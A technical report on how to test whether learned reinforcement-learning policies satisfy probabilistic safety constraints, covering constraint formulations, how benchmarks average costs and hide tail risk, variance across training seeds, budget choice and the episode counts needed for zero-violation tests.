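# Testing whether learned policies meet probabilistic safety constraints: what empirical evaluation can and cannot show

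## What it means for a learned policy to be feasible

Reinforcement learning is a way of programming a machine by trial and error. Engineers let a program try actions, usually in simulation, and adjust it towards whatever earns a higher score, instead of writing out what a robot should do in each situation. The result is a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on what the system observes. A high score does not make a policy safe, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning add constraints, such as a limit on how often the robot may hit something.

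Most environments involve chance, and few policies can avoid every violation, so many constraints limit the probability that a policy breaks a rule during a run. A policy is feasible if its true probability of breaking the rule is at or below that limit. Testers can rarely calculate this probability exactly, because the policy is a large network and the environment is a simulator or the physical world. They estimate it from a finite number of runs instead.

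### A robot, a room and a moving obstacle

Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, use a toy problem in which a robot on a five-by-five grid has to reach a corner. At every step, the robot stays put or moves one cell in one of four directions, and an obstacle does the same at random. The simulator draws both starting cells at random. The policy is a tiny network that takes four numbers, the coordinates of the robot and the obstacle, and outputs a score for each of the five actions. The robot takes the action with the highest score.

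One complete run of the policy from a random start to a fixed end is an episode. Here it ends when the robot reaches the corner or after 50 steps, and that maximum number of steps is the horizon, H. Each step brings a reward, in this case −1, so the policy earns most by arriving quickly. A step can also bring a cost. In the simplest version, every step on which robot and obstacle occupy the same cell costs 1 and every other step costs 0. The sum over the episode is its cost, C, and the rule "never share a cell" holds in an episode exactly when C = 0. (Belzner and Wirsing's own rule is more lenient and tolerates either one collision or four, depending on the experiment.)

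Such a set-up is usually called a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write it as a list: the possible states, the possible actions, the transition probabilities, the reward, the cost, the distribution of starting states, the horizon H, and a budget d for the cost of an episode.

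The violation probability p is the chance that a fixed policy breaks the rule during an episode. In the grid problem, p = P(C > 0). It depends on the network, the transition probabilities, the distribution of starting states, the horizon and which steps carry a cost. The same network would have a different p if the obstacle chased the robot or if episodes could last 100 steps.

### Three questions behind one word

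Writers use "feasible" in connection with three questions that can have different answers: whether any policy can meet the constraint, whether a particular policy meets it, and whether a test has shown that it does.

The grid example shows that a constraint can be impossible for any policy to meet. The two starting cells are independent and uniform over 25 cells, so the robot and obstacle begin on the same cell in one episode out of 25 on average. Under a strict rule that counts the starting cell, no policy can bring p below 4%, so no amount of training can meet a limit of 1%. With a model of the system, an engineer can check for this in advance. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, do this by computing the safest possible policy, ignoring all other goals, and comparing its safety with the level required. Without a model, an engineer can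 show that feasible policies exist by finding one, but even a hundred failed training runs don't show that none exists.

Theorists often assume that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget, which they call the Slater condition. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) measures the gap between the budget and the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves. If the safest policy costs 22 on average against a budget of 25, the gap is 3. This gap does not show whether a different policy meets the budget. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, during training, the existence of a strictly safe policy guarantees nothing while the learner does not know which policy it is.

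Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use an emergency-braking task to distinguish failures that no policy could avoid from failures caused by a poor policy. From some combinations of speed and distance, the car hits the obstacle whatever the controller does. From others, the outcome depends on the policy. For example, a policy trained for 50 steps fails from a starting state that a policy trained for 10,000 steps handles safely.

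A finite test can also misjudge whether a policy is feasible. Suppose the limit is 1% and a policy's true p is 2%. The policy is infeasible, but it will complete 100 test episodes without a violation about 13% of the time, since 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. A feasible policy with p = 0.5% will have at least one violation in 100 episodes about 39% of the time, and a tester who requires zero violations would then reject it.

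As Yang and colleagues point out, the literature's terms are inconsistent. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) calls a policy feasible if it stays safe from at least one starting state, which a policy with p = 99% could do. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* uses "relaxed feasibility" to mean that the learner may return a policy that exceeds the limit by a small margin. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) applies the word to the limits themselves, calling a setting feasible if some policy satisfies it. In this report, a feasible policy is one that actually satisfies the stated constraint over the stated distribution of starting states.

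### The forms a constraint can take

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways to write a safety constraint. The table gives the forms that matter most for testing, including some not in the survey. C is the cost of an episode and ε is the allowed probability.

| Form | Requirement | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
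| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | A violation in every episode, if each is small |
| Any violation in an episode (joint chance) | P(C > 0) ≤ ε | Violations of any severity in a share ε of episodes |
| Chance per step | P(step t is unsafe) ≤ ε_step, for every t | A large total risk over a long episode |
| Chance of exceeding the budget | P(C > d) ≤ ε | Cost up to d in every episode |
| Average of the worst episodes | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | Moderate cost in every episode |
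| Bounded temporal logic | P≥1−ε(□≤H φ) | The same as the joint chance |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes, written CVaR_α(C). With α = 0.1 and 100 test episodes, Tetteh and Fleming estimate it by averaging the ten highest episode costs. The exact definition, which also handles ties, is the minimum over all thresholds η of η + E[max(0, C − η)]/α. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) gave early training methods for limits on CVaR and for limits on the chance of a large cost.

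The last row comes from probabilistic computation tree logic, a language in which engineers write requirements that software can check. The letter φ stands for a condition on a single state, such as "robot and obstacle are on different cells". The box means "always" and its superscript sets the horizon, so the formula means that φ holds at every step up to H with probability at least 1 − ε. For a simple avoidance rule, this is equivalent to the joint chance constraint. But the same language can also express more complex requirements, such as "avoid the obstacle until you reach the corner, and reach it within 30 steps". A robot that avoids the obstacle by staying far from the corner fails this requirement.

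Expected cost is the most common constraint in practice. It has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so training methods built for rewards extend to it easily, and the largest group of algorithms in Wachi and colleagues' catalogue uses it. It is a weak safety standard, however, because a policy can violate the rule in every episode and still comply if the violations are small, as Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) observe in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. For example, under a budget of 25, a robot that spends exactly 25 steps of each episode in collision satisfies the constraint even though p = 100%.

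Under a joint chance constraint, an optimiser uses up the violation probability ε that the constraint allows. Schmid and colleagues give a minimal example with two actions. One has a cost of 0 and is always unsafe, and the other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the constraint requires safety in only 25% of runs, the lowest-cost policy chooses each action half the time and is safe in exactly 25%, although always choosing the second action would raise this to 50%. In their simulated delivery task, the standard method likewise produced a robot that sometimes abandoned the delivery to save energy. Belzner and Wirsing found similar behaviour in a task where the agent had to follow a moving particle without touching it, with the share of safe episodes settling just above the required 85%. A tester should therefore expect p to lie close to ε when safety and reward conflict, which is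 where feasible and infeasible policies are hardest to tell apart.

### Converting one form into another

A report may use one form of a safety constraint when the reader needs another. Some conversions between forms are exact, some work in only one direction, and several are too weak to use.

Any chance constraint can be written exactly as an expected-cost constraint. If an episode costs 1 when any violation occurs and 0 otherwise, its expected cost is the violation probability p. Tangri and Calliess point out that this cost gives a very sparse training signal when violations are rare. To estimate p in testing, it is enough to record whether each episode had a violation.

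**From unsafe steps to unsafe episodes.** The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (Boole's inequality). Applied to the steps of an episode, this gives

P(any step is unsafe) ≤ Σ P(step t is unsafe) = E[number of unsafe steps].

When each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the right-hand side is the expected cost, so a policy with E[C] ≤ ε also has p ≤ ε. For ε = 1%, this requires a budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps per episode. The benchmark tasks that Tetteh and Fleming evaluated have a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, which is 2,500 times larger.

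A policy can meet the limit on p and still exceed the tiny budget on unsafe steps. Suppose a policy stays safe in 99 episodes out of 100 and in the other one gets stuck in an unsafe region for all 1,000 steps. Its p is 1%, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 10. Enforcing the budget therefore rules out policies that meet the real requirement, and Chen and colleagues prove that the best reward under the budget is never higher than under the joint chance constraint and may be lower. In *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Paternain (2024) define a range of constraints between these two by counting safe windows of w consecutive steps. An episode of H steps has H − w + 1 such windows, and if the expected number of wholly safe ones is at least H − w + 1 − ε, then p ≤ ε. This condition is the budget on unsafe steps when w = 1 and the joint chance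 constraint when w = H.

Discounting can weaken the guarantee. Many training algorithms multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1, so that later violations count for less. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a discounted limit built to secure p ≤ ε secures only p ≤ κε, where κ is the average of γ⁻ᵗ over the episode. For 500 steps and γ = 0.99, κ is about 30, so training towards 1% guarantees only that p is at most about 30%. The actual p may be far lower, but finding out requires a test. In their experiments with a humanoid robot and a drone, Mestres and colleagues trained on a discounted cumulative cost because the all-or-nothing constraint tended to stall learning. They then measured the share of episodes with at least one violation.

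**From a rate per step to a rate per episode.** If each step independently has a 0.0001 chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, over 1,000 steps and about 18% over 2,000. To keep that chance to 1% over a 1,000-step episode, the rate per step has to be about 0.00001.

That calculation depends heavily on independence between steps, but real violations tend to cluster, since a robot that has hit a wall is often still touching it a moment later. With the same 0.0001 chance of violation at every step, p over 1,000 steps can be anything from 0.01%, if the violations fill every step of a few episodes, to 10%, if no episode contains more than one. A tester who has the raw episodes should therefore count the unsafe ones directly rather than infer p from the rate per step. The value of p is also meaningless without H, and unlimited horizons need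 separate treatment because any violation that keeps a fixed chance of occurring at each step will eventually occur.

**From average cost to large costs.** Markov's inequality states that a nonnegative cost with mean E[C] reaches a level a with probability at most E[C]/a. A mean of 25 is therefore compatible with a cost of 100 or more in a quarter of all episodes, and the inequality gives no information about the chance of exceeding 25. The bound is weak because it must hold for every nonnegative cost with the same mean, but even a simple policy can reach it. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy with cost 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and cost 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, and its chance of reaching 100 is 10%, the maximum Markov's inequality allows. Its CVaR for the worst tenth of episodes is 100.

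Knowing the variance can tighten the bound. Cantelli's inequality, which Tangri and Calliess build into their training method, limits the chance that a cost exceeds its mean by λ or more to at most σ²/(σ² + λ²), where σ is the standard deviation. For a steady policy with mean cost 10 and σ = 5, the chance of reaching 25 is at most 10%, while Markov's inequality gives 40%. The all-or-nothing policy in the previous paragraph has σ = 30, so Cantelli's bound is 80%, which is looser than Markov's 40% and far above the true 10%.

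A CVaR limit bounds both the probability of a violation and the expected cost. If CVaR_ε(C) ≤ d, then P(C > d) ≤ ε, because if more than a share ε of episodes had costs above d, the average of the worst share ε would also exceed d. It also follows that E[C] ≤ d, since the average of the worst episodes is never below the average of all of them. However, a policy can meet the probability limit without meeting the CVaR limit. A policy with a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 100 and zero in the rest exceeds a limit of 25 only 1% of the time, but the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes is 100. Whether that should count against it depends on whether a large violation is worse than a small one. For a collision with a person it probably is, so a limit on p alone would be inadequate because it ignores the size of violations.

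### Chance in the world and confidence in the test

A claim based on testing needs two numbers because there are two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from the environment. The obstacle moves at random, so even someone who knew p exactly could not predict the outcome of the next episode. The allowed violation probability ε limits how often this randomness may lead to a violation. The second comes from the tester's limited data, which may lead the test to pass a policy whose p exceeds ε. The accepted chance of this error is δ. Running more episodes can reduce δ but does not affect p, which changes only if someone changes the policy or its surroundings. In Belzner and Wirsing's method, PSyCo, the requirement includes both numbers. For the particle task, the requirement was safety with probability at least 0.85 and confidence at least 0.98, so ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.02.

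People often confuse confidence in a test result with the policy's probability of meeting the constraint, especially when both are 99%. "The policy is 99% safe" means that its violation probability p is 1%. "We are 99% confident that p is at most 1%" means that the policy passed a test that would wrongly pass a policy with p above 1% at most once in 100 tries. The policy that passed may have p = 0.9% or p = 0.001%. Raising the confidence to 99.99% would strengthen the evidence without making the policy safer, and a tester could be 99.99% confident that p is at most 20%. Even if p is at most 1%, the policy could still produce about ten violations in 1,000 runs in use.

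The chance that a passing policy is infeasible depends on which policies were submitted, so it is not the same as δ. If a laboratory submits only infeasible policies, every policy that passes is infeasible, however small δ is.

### Notation

Different papers use the same letters for different things, and the conflicting uses of δ are the most likely to mislead readers. Mestres et al. and Chen et al. use δ for the allowed violation probability, so when they call a policy safe at level 1 − δ, they mean that p ≤ δ, without reference to any test.

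| Symbol | Meaning here | Letters in other works |
|---|---|---|
| p | True violation probability of a fixed policy | |
| ε | Allowed violation probability | δ in Mestres and colleagues and Chen and colleagues; 1 − α in Schmid and colleagues |
| δ | Accepted chance of passing a policy with p > ε; the confidence is 1 − δ | |
| N | Number of episodes tested | Schmid and colleagues use N for the horizon |
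| k | Number of those episodes with a violation | |
| H | Horizon: the maximum number of steps in an episode | T in Mestres and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, where counting starts at zero |
| d | Budget for the cost C of an episode | ℓ in Tangri and Calliess; ξ in Wachi and colleagues, who also use it for ε |

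## How benchmarks measure feasibility and what their averages hide

Most published evidence about the safety of learned policies comes from a few simulated benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, which lets researchers compare training algorithms without each building a simulator. The main ones score safety by average cost, so a reader can't learn anything about p from a results table without knowing which episodes and policies went into each average.

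### What the simulator records

Safety-Gymnasium is the most widely used benchmark for safe learning with simulated robots. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an extension of OpenAI's earlier Safety Gym suite. In the navigation tasks, a small robot earns reward for reaching goals, pressing buttons or pushing a box. The arena contains hazards (areas the robot should not enter), fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. Task names combine the robot, the task and the difficulty, so PointGoal1 is the easier version of the Goal task for the Point robot. In the velocity tasks, simulated runners such as HalfCheetah and Hopper earn reward for moving forward but must stay under a speed limit.

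The simulator outputs a cost as well as a reward at every step. In navigation tasks, the cost is the number of violations at that step. In velocity tasks, it is 1 if the robot is moving too fast and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and researchers commonly compare its total cost with a budget of 25. The total doesn't distinguish one violation lasting 25 steps from 25 separate violations lasting one step each.

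Ji and colleagues define feasible policies as those whose expected cost is within the threshold. Their formula and the training targets of many algorithms discount later costs, but Tetteh and Fleming point out that evaluation uses the undiscounted total. So even the reported average differs slightly from the quantity that the algorithm controlled.

### How papers turn a cost into the word "safe"

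Training is random because the network starts from random weights and the simulator produces random episodes. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and each new seed gives a new policy. Researchers typically train several policies with the same algorithm, run each for multiple episodes, and average all the costs. If the average is within the budget, they call the algorithm safe on that task.

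In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) follow this procedure at an unusually large scale. Their benchmark runs on graphics processors and has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They compare seven safe-learning algorithms with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. For each combination they train ten policies, run each final policy for 128 episodes, and require an average cost below 25. Some costs depend on how severe the violation is. In one task, a humanoid has to stay below a low ceiling, and the cost grows with how far it rises above that limit, so a total of 25 does not mean 25 unsafe steps.

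A separate benchmark, Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), covers offline learning, in which an algorithm learns from recorded episodes and cannot try out actions. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected recordings for 38 tasks. They divide a policy's mean episode cost by the limit and count the policy as safe if the result is at most 1. They put "safety compliance" first among their criteria and describe it as violating no safety constraint at all, but the formula tests only the much weaker limit on expected cost.

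*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the DSRL rule to three policies per algorithm and task, with 20 episodes per policy. Twenty episodes is a small sample for judging an individual policy, since a policy that violates the rule in 5% of episodes will complete all 20 without a violation about 36% of the time.

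A few papers also report a measure much closer to p. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) lists the share of episodes with zero cost next to the mean cost. On the harder version of the Point Goal task, its method had a mean cost of 18, within the usual budget of 25. But only 68% of the episodes were free of violations, so under a strict rule that allows none, the estimate of p is 32%. These figures come from the last 50 episodes of training. Each round of training used 20 full-length episodes, so those 50 span at least three versions of the policy. The figures therefore describe the end of training rather than one fixed policy.

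| Work | Budget | Episodes per policy | Policies per algorithm and task | Measure of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomilin and colleagues | 25 | 128 | 10 | Mean cost |
| Keswani and colleagues | 10 or 5 | 20 | 3 | Mean cost divided by the limit |
| Wagner and colleagues | 0 | Last 50 of training | 5 | Mean cost and share of episodes without a violation |
| Tetteh and Fleming | 25 | 100 | 1 to 5 | Mean cost and average cost of the worst tenth |

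### The worst tenth of episodes

In an October 2026 study, Tetteh and Fleming measured how much a mean can hide. They took policies from five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and ran each policy for 100 episodes, each with a new arena layout. Three of the algorithms are Lagrangian methods, which subtract a penalty for cost from the reward and raise the penalty when the mean cost is over budget. The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, limit how much each update can change the policy while trying to keep its expected cost within the budget. For each policy, they calculated the mean return (the total reward of an episode), the mean cost, and the average cost of the ten worst episodes, which they call the tail. They then averaged these results over the available training runs.

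| Task | Algorithm | Tail ÷ budget | Tail cost | Mean cost | Return | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.4 | 110 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 4.6 | 116 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 5.4 | 134 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 5.6 | 139 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 9.2 | 229 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 9.8 | 246 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
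| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 14.1 | 353 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 14.0 | 350 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 18.2 | 455 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |

The tail was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine rows also exceed the budget on average, so an ordinary mean-cost test would have caught them. Only CPO fits the paper's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, with a mean cost of 19 and a tail of 139. Per 100 episodes, the worst ten account for 1,390 of a total cost of about 1,900, and the other ninety average less than 6 each. CPO's return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the three best algorithms on the same task, so it had largely stopped doing the task and still had very bad episodes.

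In a later experiment in the same paper, on PointPush1, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail of 76. Tetteh and Fleming's own method had a mean of 20 and a tail of 204, so practically all of its cost fell in the worst ten episodes out of 100.

A policy can go over budget less often than another and still have a larger tail. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, training one policy for each setting. With one hazard, 90% of episodes stayed within the budget and the tail was 40.9. With two hazards, 94% stayed within it, but the tail was 116.2. Which policy is preferable on safety grounds depends on whether one cares about how often a policy exceeds the budget or how badly.

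**Tightening the constraint.** The obvious response to a bad tail is a stricter constraint, and Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1:

- One trained a network to predict which states could still avoid a violation, and made the policy put safety first in the others.
- Another gave the policy a running total of its remaining budget and replaced the reward with a penalty once the budget ran out.
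- The third raised the Lagrangian penalty in response to the worst recent episodes instead of the mean.
- The last learned the whole distribution of future costs and penalised its upper end.

None of them worked. As the penalties became stronger, the return fell towards zero, while the tail on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the tail was between 200 and 420 under the two kinds of constraint tested. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, which would make it hard to penalise danger without also penalising progress, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Each setting was run with a single seed, so the evidence about any particular setting is weak, although the pattern is consistent.

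Tail control worked much better on the velocity tasks. Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, penalises the predicted upper end of the cost distribution and explores actions that look promising under optimistic estimates. It kept the tail within the limit of 25 for every policy on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and for four out of five on Walker2d. A simpler approach, training SAC-Lagrangian towards a lower budget (10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper), gave a tail of 0 on both tasks when tested against 25, though with only one seed each.

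Their explanation is that an algorithm can control the tail when safe episodes with high returns are common. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of episodes were safe. The explanation is plausible, but the tail was controllable on all the velocity tasks and none of the navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible.

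The tail estimates are also noisy, because each rests on ten episodes. Suppose a policy has a cost of 300 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its true average cost over the worst tenth of episodes is 30, which is over budget. About 37% of 100-episode tests will include no bad episodes, so the policy will pass with an estimate of 0. One bad episode gives the correct estimate of 30, and two give 60. Averaging the worst tenth reveals large, fairly common failures that the mean hides, but misses any that don't occur during the test.

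### Many episodes or many training runs

A results table usually combines the reliability of a fixed policy, which matters to someone about to use it, with the reliability of a training algorithm, which matters to someone about to train a new policy. Running more episodes helps estimate the policy's reliability, but estimating the algorithm's reliability also requires more training runs.

In Tetteh and Fleming's example, a policy has 90 episodes at cost 0 and ten at cost 100, so its mean cost is 10. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode has the same mean, as does an algorithm that produces nine policies that never violate the rule and a tenth with a cost of 100 every time. A table would list all three as "10", within a budget of 25. But p is 10% for the first, 100% for the second, and either 0 or 100% for the third, depending on which policy the user receives.

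An average over seeds can meet the budget even when most of the policies fail. If nine policies each have a mean cost of 27 and a tenth has a mean cost of 5, the overall average is 24.8, so the algorithm counts as safe although nine of the policies are over budget. A single failed training run can also make an algorithm count as unsafe. Four policies with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 150 average 30, which is over budget.

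Something similar appears to have happened in published results. Keswani and colleagues state that their method, FOCAL, satisfies the constraints on every task. On one of these, CarGoal2, its normalised cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 across three training runs. Costs can't be negative, so three costs that average 0.65 have a standard deviation of at most about 1.13, which occurs when two of them are zero. One of the three policies must therefore have scored about 1.9, nearly twice the limit, while the other two scored close to zero. An earlier method called LSPC scored 0.62 ± 1.07 on a swimming task, which implies one policy at about 1.86 and two close to zero. Both entries count as safe. A few bad episodes could explain the high scores, since each policy was tested on only 20, but such a small test also can't show that those policies are within the limit.

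In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) call one of their algorithms feasible on PointGoal, where its cost was 23.3 ± 11.4 against a limit of 25. If 11.4 is the standard deviation across training runs and the costs are roughly normal, about 44% of the policies would exceed the limit.

More episodes can't make up for too few training runs. Let B be the standard deviation of the mean cost from one policy to another, and W the standard deviation from one episode to another for the same policy. With S policies and N episodes each, the standard error of the overall average is approximately

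√(B²/S + W²/(S·N)).

Suppose mean cost varies between trained policies with standard deviation B = 20, and episode cost varies within each policy with standard deviation W = 60. Testing three policies for 100 episodes each estimates the average cost across policies with a standard error of 12.1. Running 10,000 episodes per policy only reduces the standard error to 11.6, because the differences between the three policies remain. Spreading the original 300 episodes over 30 policies would reduce it to 5.0, but requires 27 more training runs. For someone who has already chosen a policy, B is irrelevant. The standard error of that policy's mean cost after N episodes is 60/√N, which is 6 after 100 episodes and 0.6 after 10,000.

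Tomilin and colleagues measured how many seeds a comparison needs by training each algorithm 20 times on the eight easiest tasks. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Small samples can also look more precise than they are. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results and later ones did not.

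In their main comparison, Tetteh and Fleming call a method safe only if every seed is within the budget, so good policies cannot offset a bad one in an average. PPO-Lagrangian fails this test on Hopper even though its tail averages 18. But the test is harder to pass with more seeds. If 90% of an algorithm's policies are within the budget, it will pass 73% of the time with three seeds and only 35% of the time with ten. OQ-SAC failed on Walker2d because one of its five policies had a tail of 28.3, and a random selection of three of the five would have missed that policy 40% of the time. Reporting the number of policies trained, the number that met the budget, and each policy's cost is more informative.

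### What a ranking by mean cost supports

Mean cost is a fair test of the standard algorithms, which are designed to keep expected cost within a budget. A Lagrangian method, for example, adjusts its penalty according to the gap between the mean cost and the budget, so two policies with the same mean lead to the same adjustment, however different their worst episodes are. If the tail of the cost distribution is unacceptable, the choice of constraint is at least as much the cause as the algorithm.

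For some kinds of harm, the total is also what matters. Milosevic and colleagues give fuel and total exposure as examples, and Wagner and colleagues give a robot that has to finish its mission before its battery runs out. But a hundred careful trips don't compensate for a collision with a person.

The mean also takes relatively few episodes to estimate, because every episode contributes to it, while the average of the worst tenth uses only ten episodes out of 100. Evaluators can further reduce the noise in comparisons by giving every policy the same starting conditions, as Tetteh and Fleming did by reusing 100 random seeds for evaluation.

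Ranking the algorithms that meet the budget by reward helps in deciding which one to try first on a similar task. But Tomilin and colleagues found that changing one general training setting raised the reward of three algorithms on Point Push from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS, the previous leader. The original ranking therefore partly reflected how well each algorithm's settings suited the task. On two of their eight easiest tasks, even PPO, which ignores cost, stayed within the budget, so meeting the budget on those tasks is not evidence that an algorithm can enforce a constraint.

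The ranking can't provide an estimate of p. In Wagner and colleagues' results for the Hopper velocity task, PCPO had a higher mean cost than PPO-Lagrangian (3.9 versus 2.9) but violated the speed limit in fewer episodes (28% versus 42%). The results varied so much between seeds that more runs might change the order. Still, in these runs, which algorithm looked safer depended on the measure used, and a reader couldn't have known this from the mean costs alone.

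A ranking is also relative, so the best algorithm may still be unacceptable. In Tetteh and Fleming's comparison of standard algorithms, TRPO-Lagrangian has the smallest tail, but that tail is still 4.4 times the budget. To judge whether a policy meets a limit on p, a reader needs the number of episodes and violations for that policy. Any evaluator who computes a mean cost already has both numbers, so reporting them requires no more simulation.

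### Choosing the budget after seeing the results

The budget determines whether a result counts as safe, and it is often a convention rather than a property of the task. In Tetteh and Fleming's comparison, CPO is the only algorithm that meets the mean-cost constraint on PointGoal1 with a budget of 25. With the same policies and violations, SAC-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian would also meet a budget of 50, and TRPO-Lagrangian would rank first with a return of 25.7. No algorithm would meet a budget of 15.

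DSRL's limits have changed in this way. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the original limits as 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 10, 20 and 40 for the rest, with the normalised cost averaged over the three. *FAWAC* (2024) also averages over three limits, using the lower set of 10, 20 and 40. Keswani and colleagues follow more recent work and use a single limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the others.

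The difference is large enough to change whether a policy counts as safe. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded data without using the limit, so its policy is the same whatever the limit is. On CarGoal2, Keswani and colleagues report a normalised cost of 3.30 for it, or about 33 per episode, which is unsafe under their rule. Under the original rule, the same cost would give scores of 1.65, 0.83 and 0.41. Their average is 0.96, so the policy would count as safe despite exceeding the strictest of the three limits by 65%. Results from papers that use different limits are therefore not comparable, even when the papers all use DSRL and define safe as a score of at most 1.

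When the budget is changed before training, the algorithm can respond to it. Tomilin and colleagues retrained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each of them. Tightening the budget by 10 reduced reward considerably more than loosening it by 10 increased it. Wagner and colleagues show how much a looser budget can affect p. On the Swimmer velocity task, CPO completed 99% of its episodes without a violation when the budget was 0, but only 0.1% when it was 15, even though a budget of 15 allows only a small share of a 1,000-step episode to be unsafe.

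An engineer can also train towards a stricter budget than the one used in the test, as Tetteh and Fleming did when they trained towards 10 or 5 and tested against 25. This leaves a margin for error without weakening the test, provided that the final budget was fixed before anyone saw the costs. The other choices that define the test also need to be fixed in advance, including the horizon, which steps carry a cost, and the fraction of episodes in the tail. CPO's policies on PointGoal1 pass if the tail includes all episodes and fail if it includes only the worst tenth, so an evaluator who sets the fraction after seeing the costs can decide whether they pass.

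## Choosing a statistical test and the number of episodes

Once a tester has fixed the rule, the horizon and the budget, they can estimate p by counting the episodes that break the rule. Each episode either breaks it or doesn't, so the problem is like estimating a coin's bias from N tosses, which statisticians solved long ago and standard software can do. Testers can still go wrong by using a formula that is inaccurate when violations are rare, or by running so few episodes that even a very safe policy will probably fail the test.

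### The basic procedure

1. Freeze the policy, so that no further training changes it.
2. Choose ε, δ and N before running anything.
3. Run N episodes, drawing a new start and new disturbances for each one from the test distribution.
4. Count the episodes with a violation, k.
5. Compute an upper bound on p that holds with confidence 1 − δ, and pass the policy if the bound is at most ε.

Freezing the policy ensures that all N episodes have the same violation probability p. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which trains policies on filtered recordings, notes that the policy is a fixed function once training ends, so the number of test episodes over budget follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k violations is then C(N, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes out of N.

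The episodes also have to be new. If the tester has already used them to train or select the policy, a low violation count may partly reflect luck. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) avoids this by validating each candidate policy on episodes not used to optimise it.

### The zero-violation rule

The simplest test passes a policy only if it completes all N episodes without a violation. A policy with violation probability p does so with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For an infeasible policy, p is above ε, so its chance of passing is below (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this to at most δ and taking logarithms gives

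N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = δ = 1%, the right-hand side is 458.2, so the test needs 459 episodes.

When ε is small, N is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε, which is 3/ε at 95% confidence and 4.6/ε at 99%. Tightening the limit therefore adds far more episodes than raising the confidence. At 99% confidence, lowering ε from 1% to 0.1% raises N from 459 to 4,603, while keeping ε at 1% and raising the confidence to 99.9% only raises N to 688.

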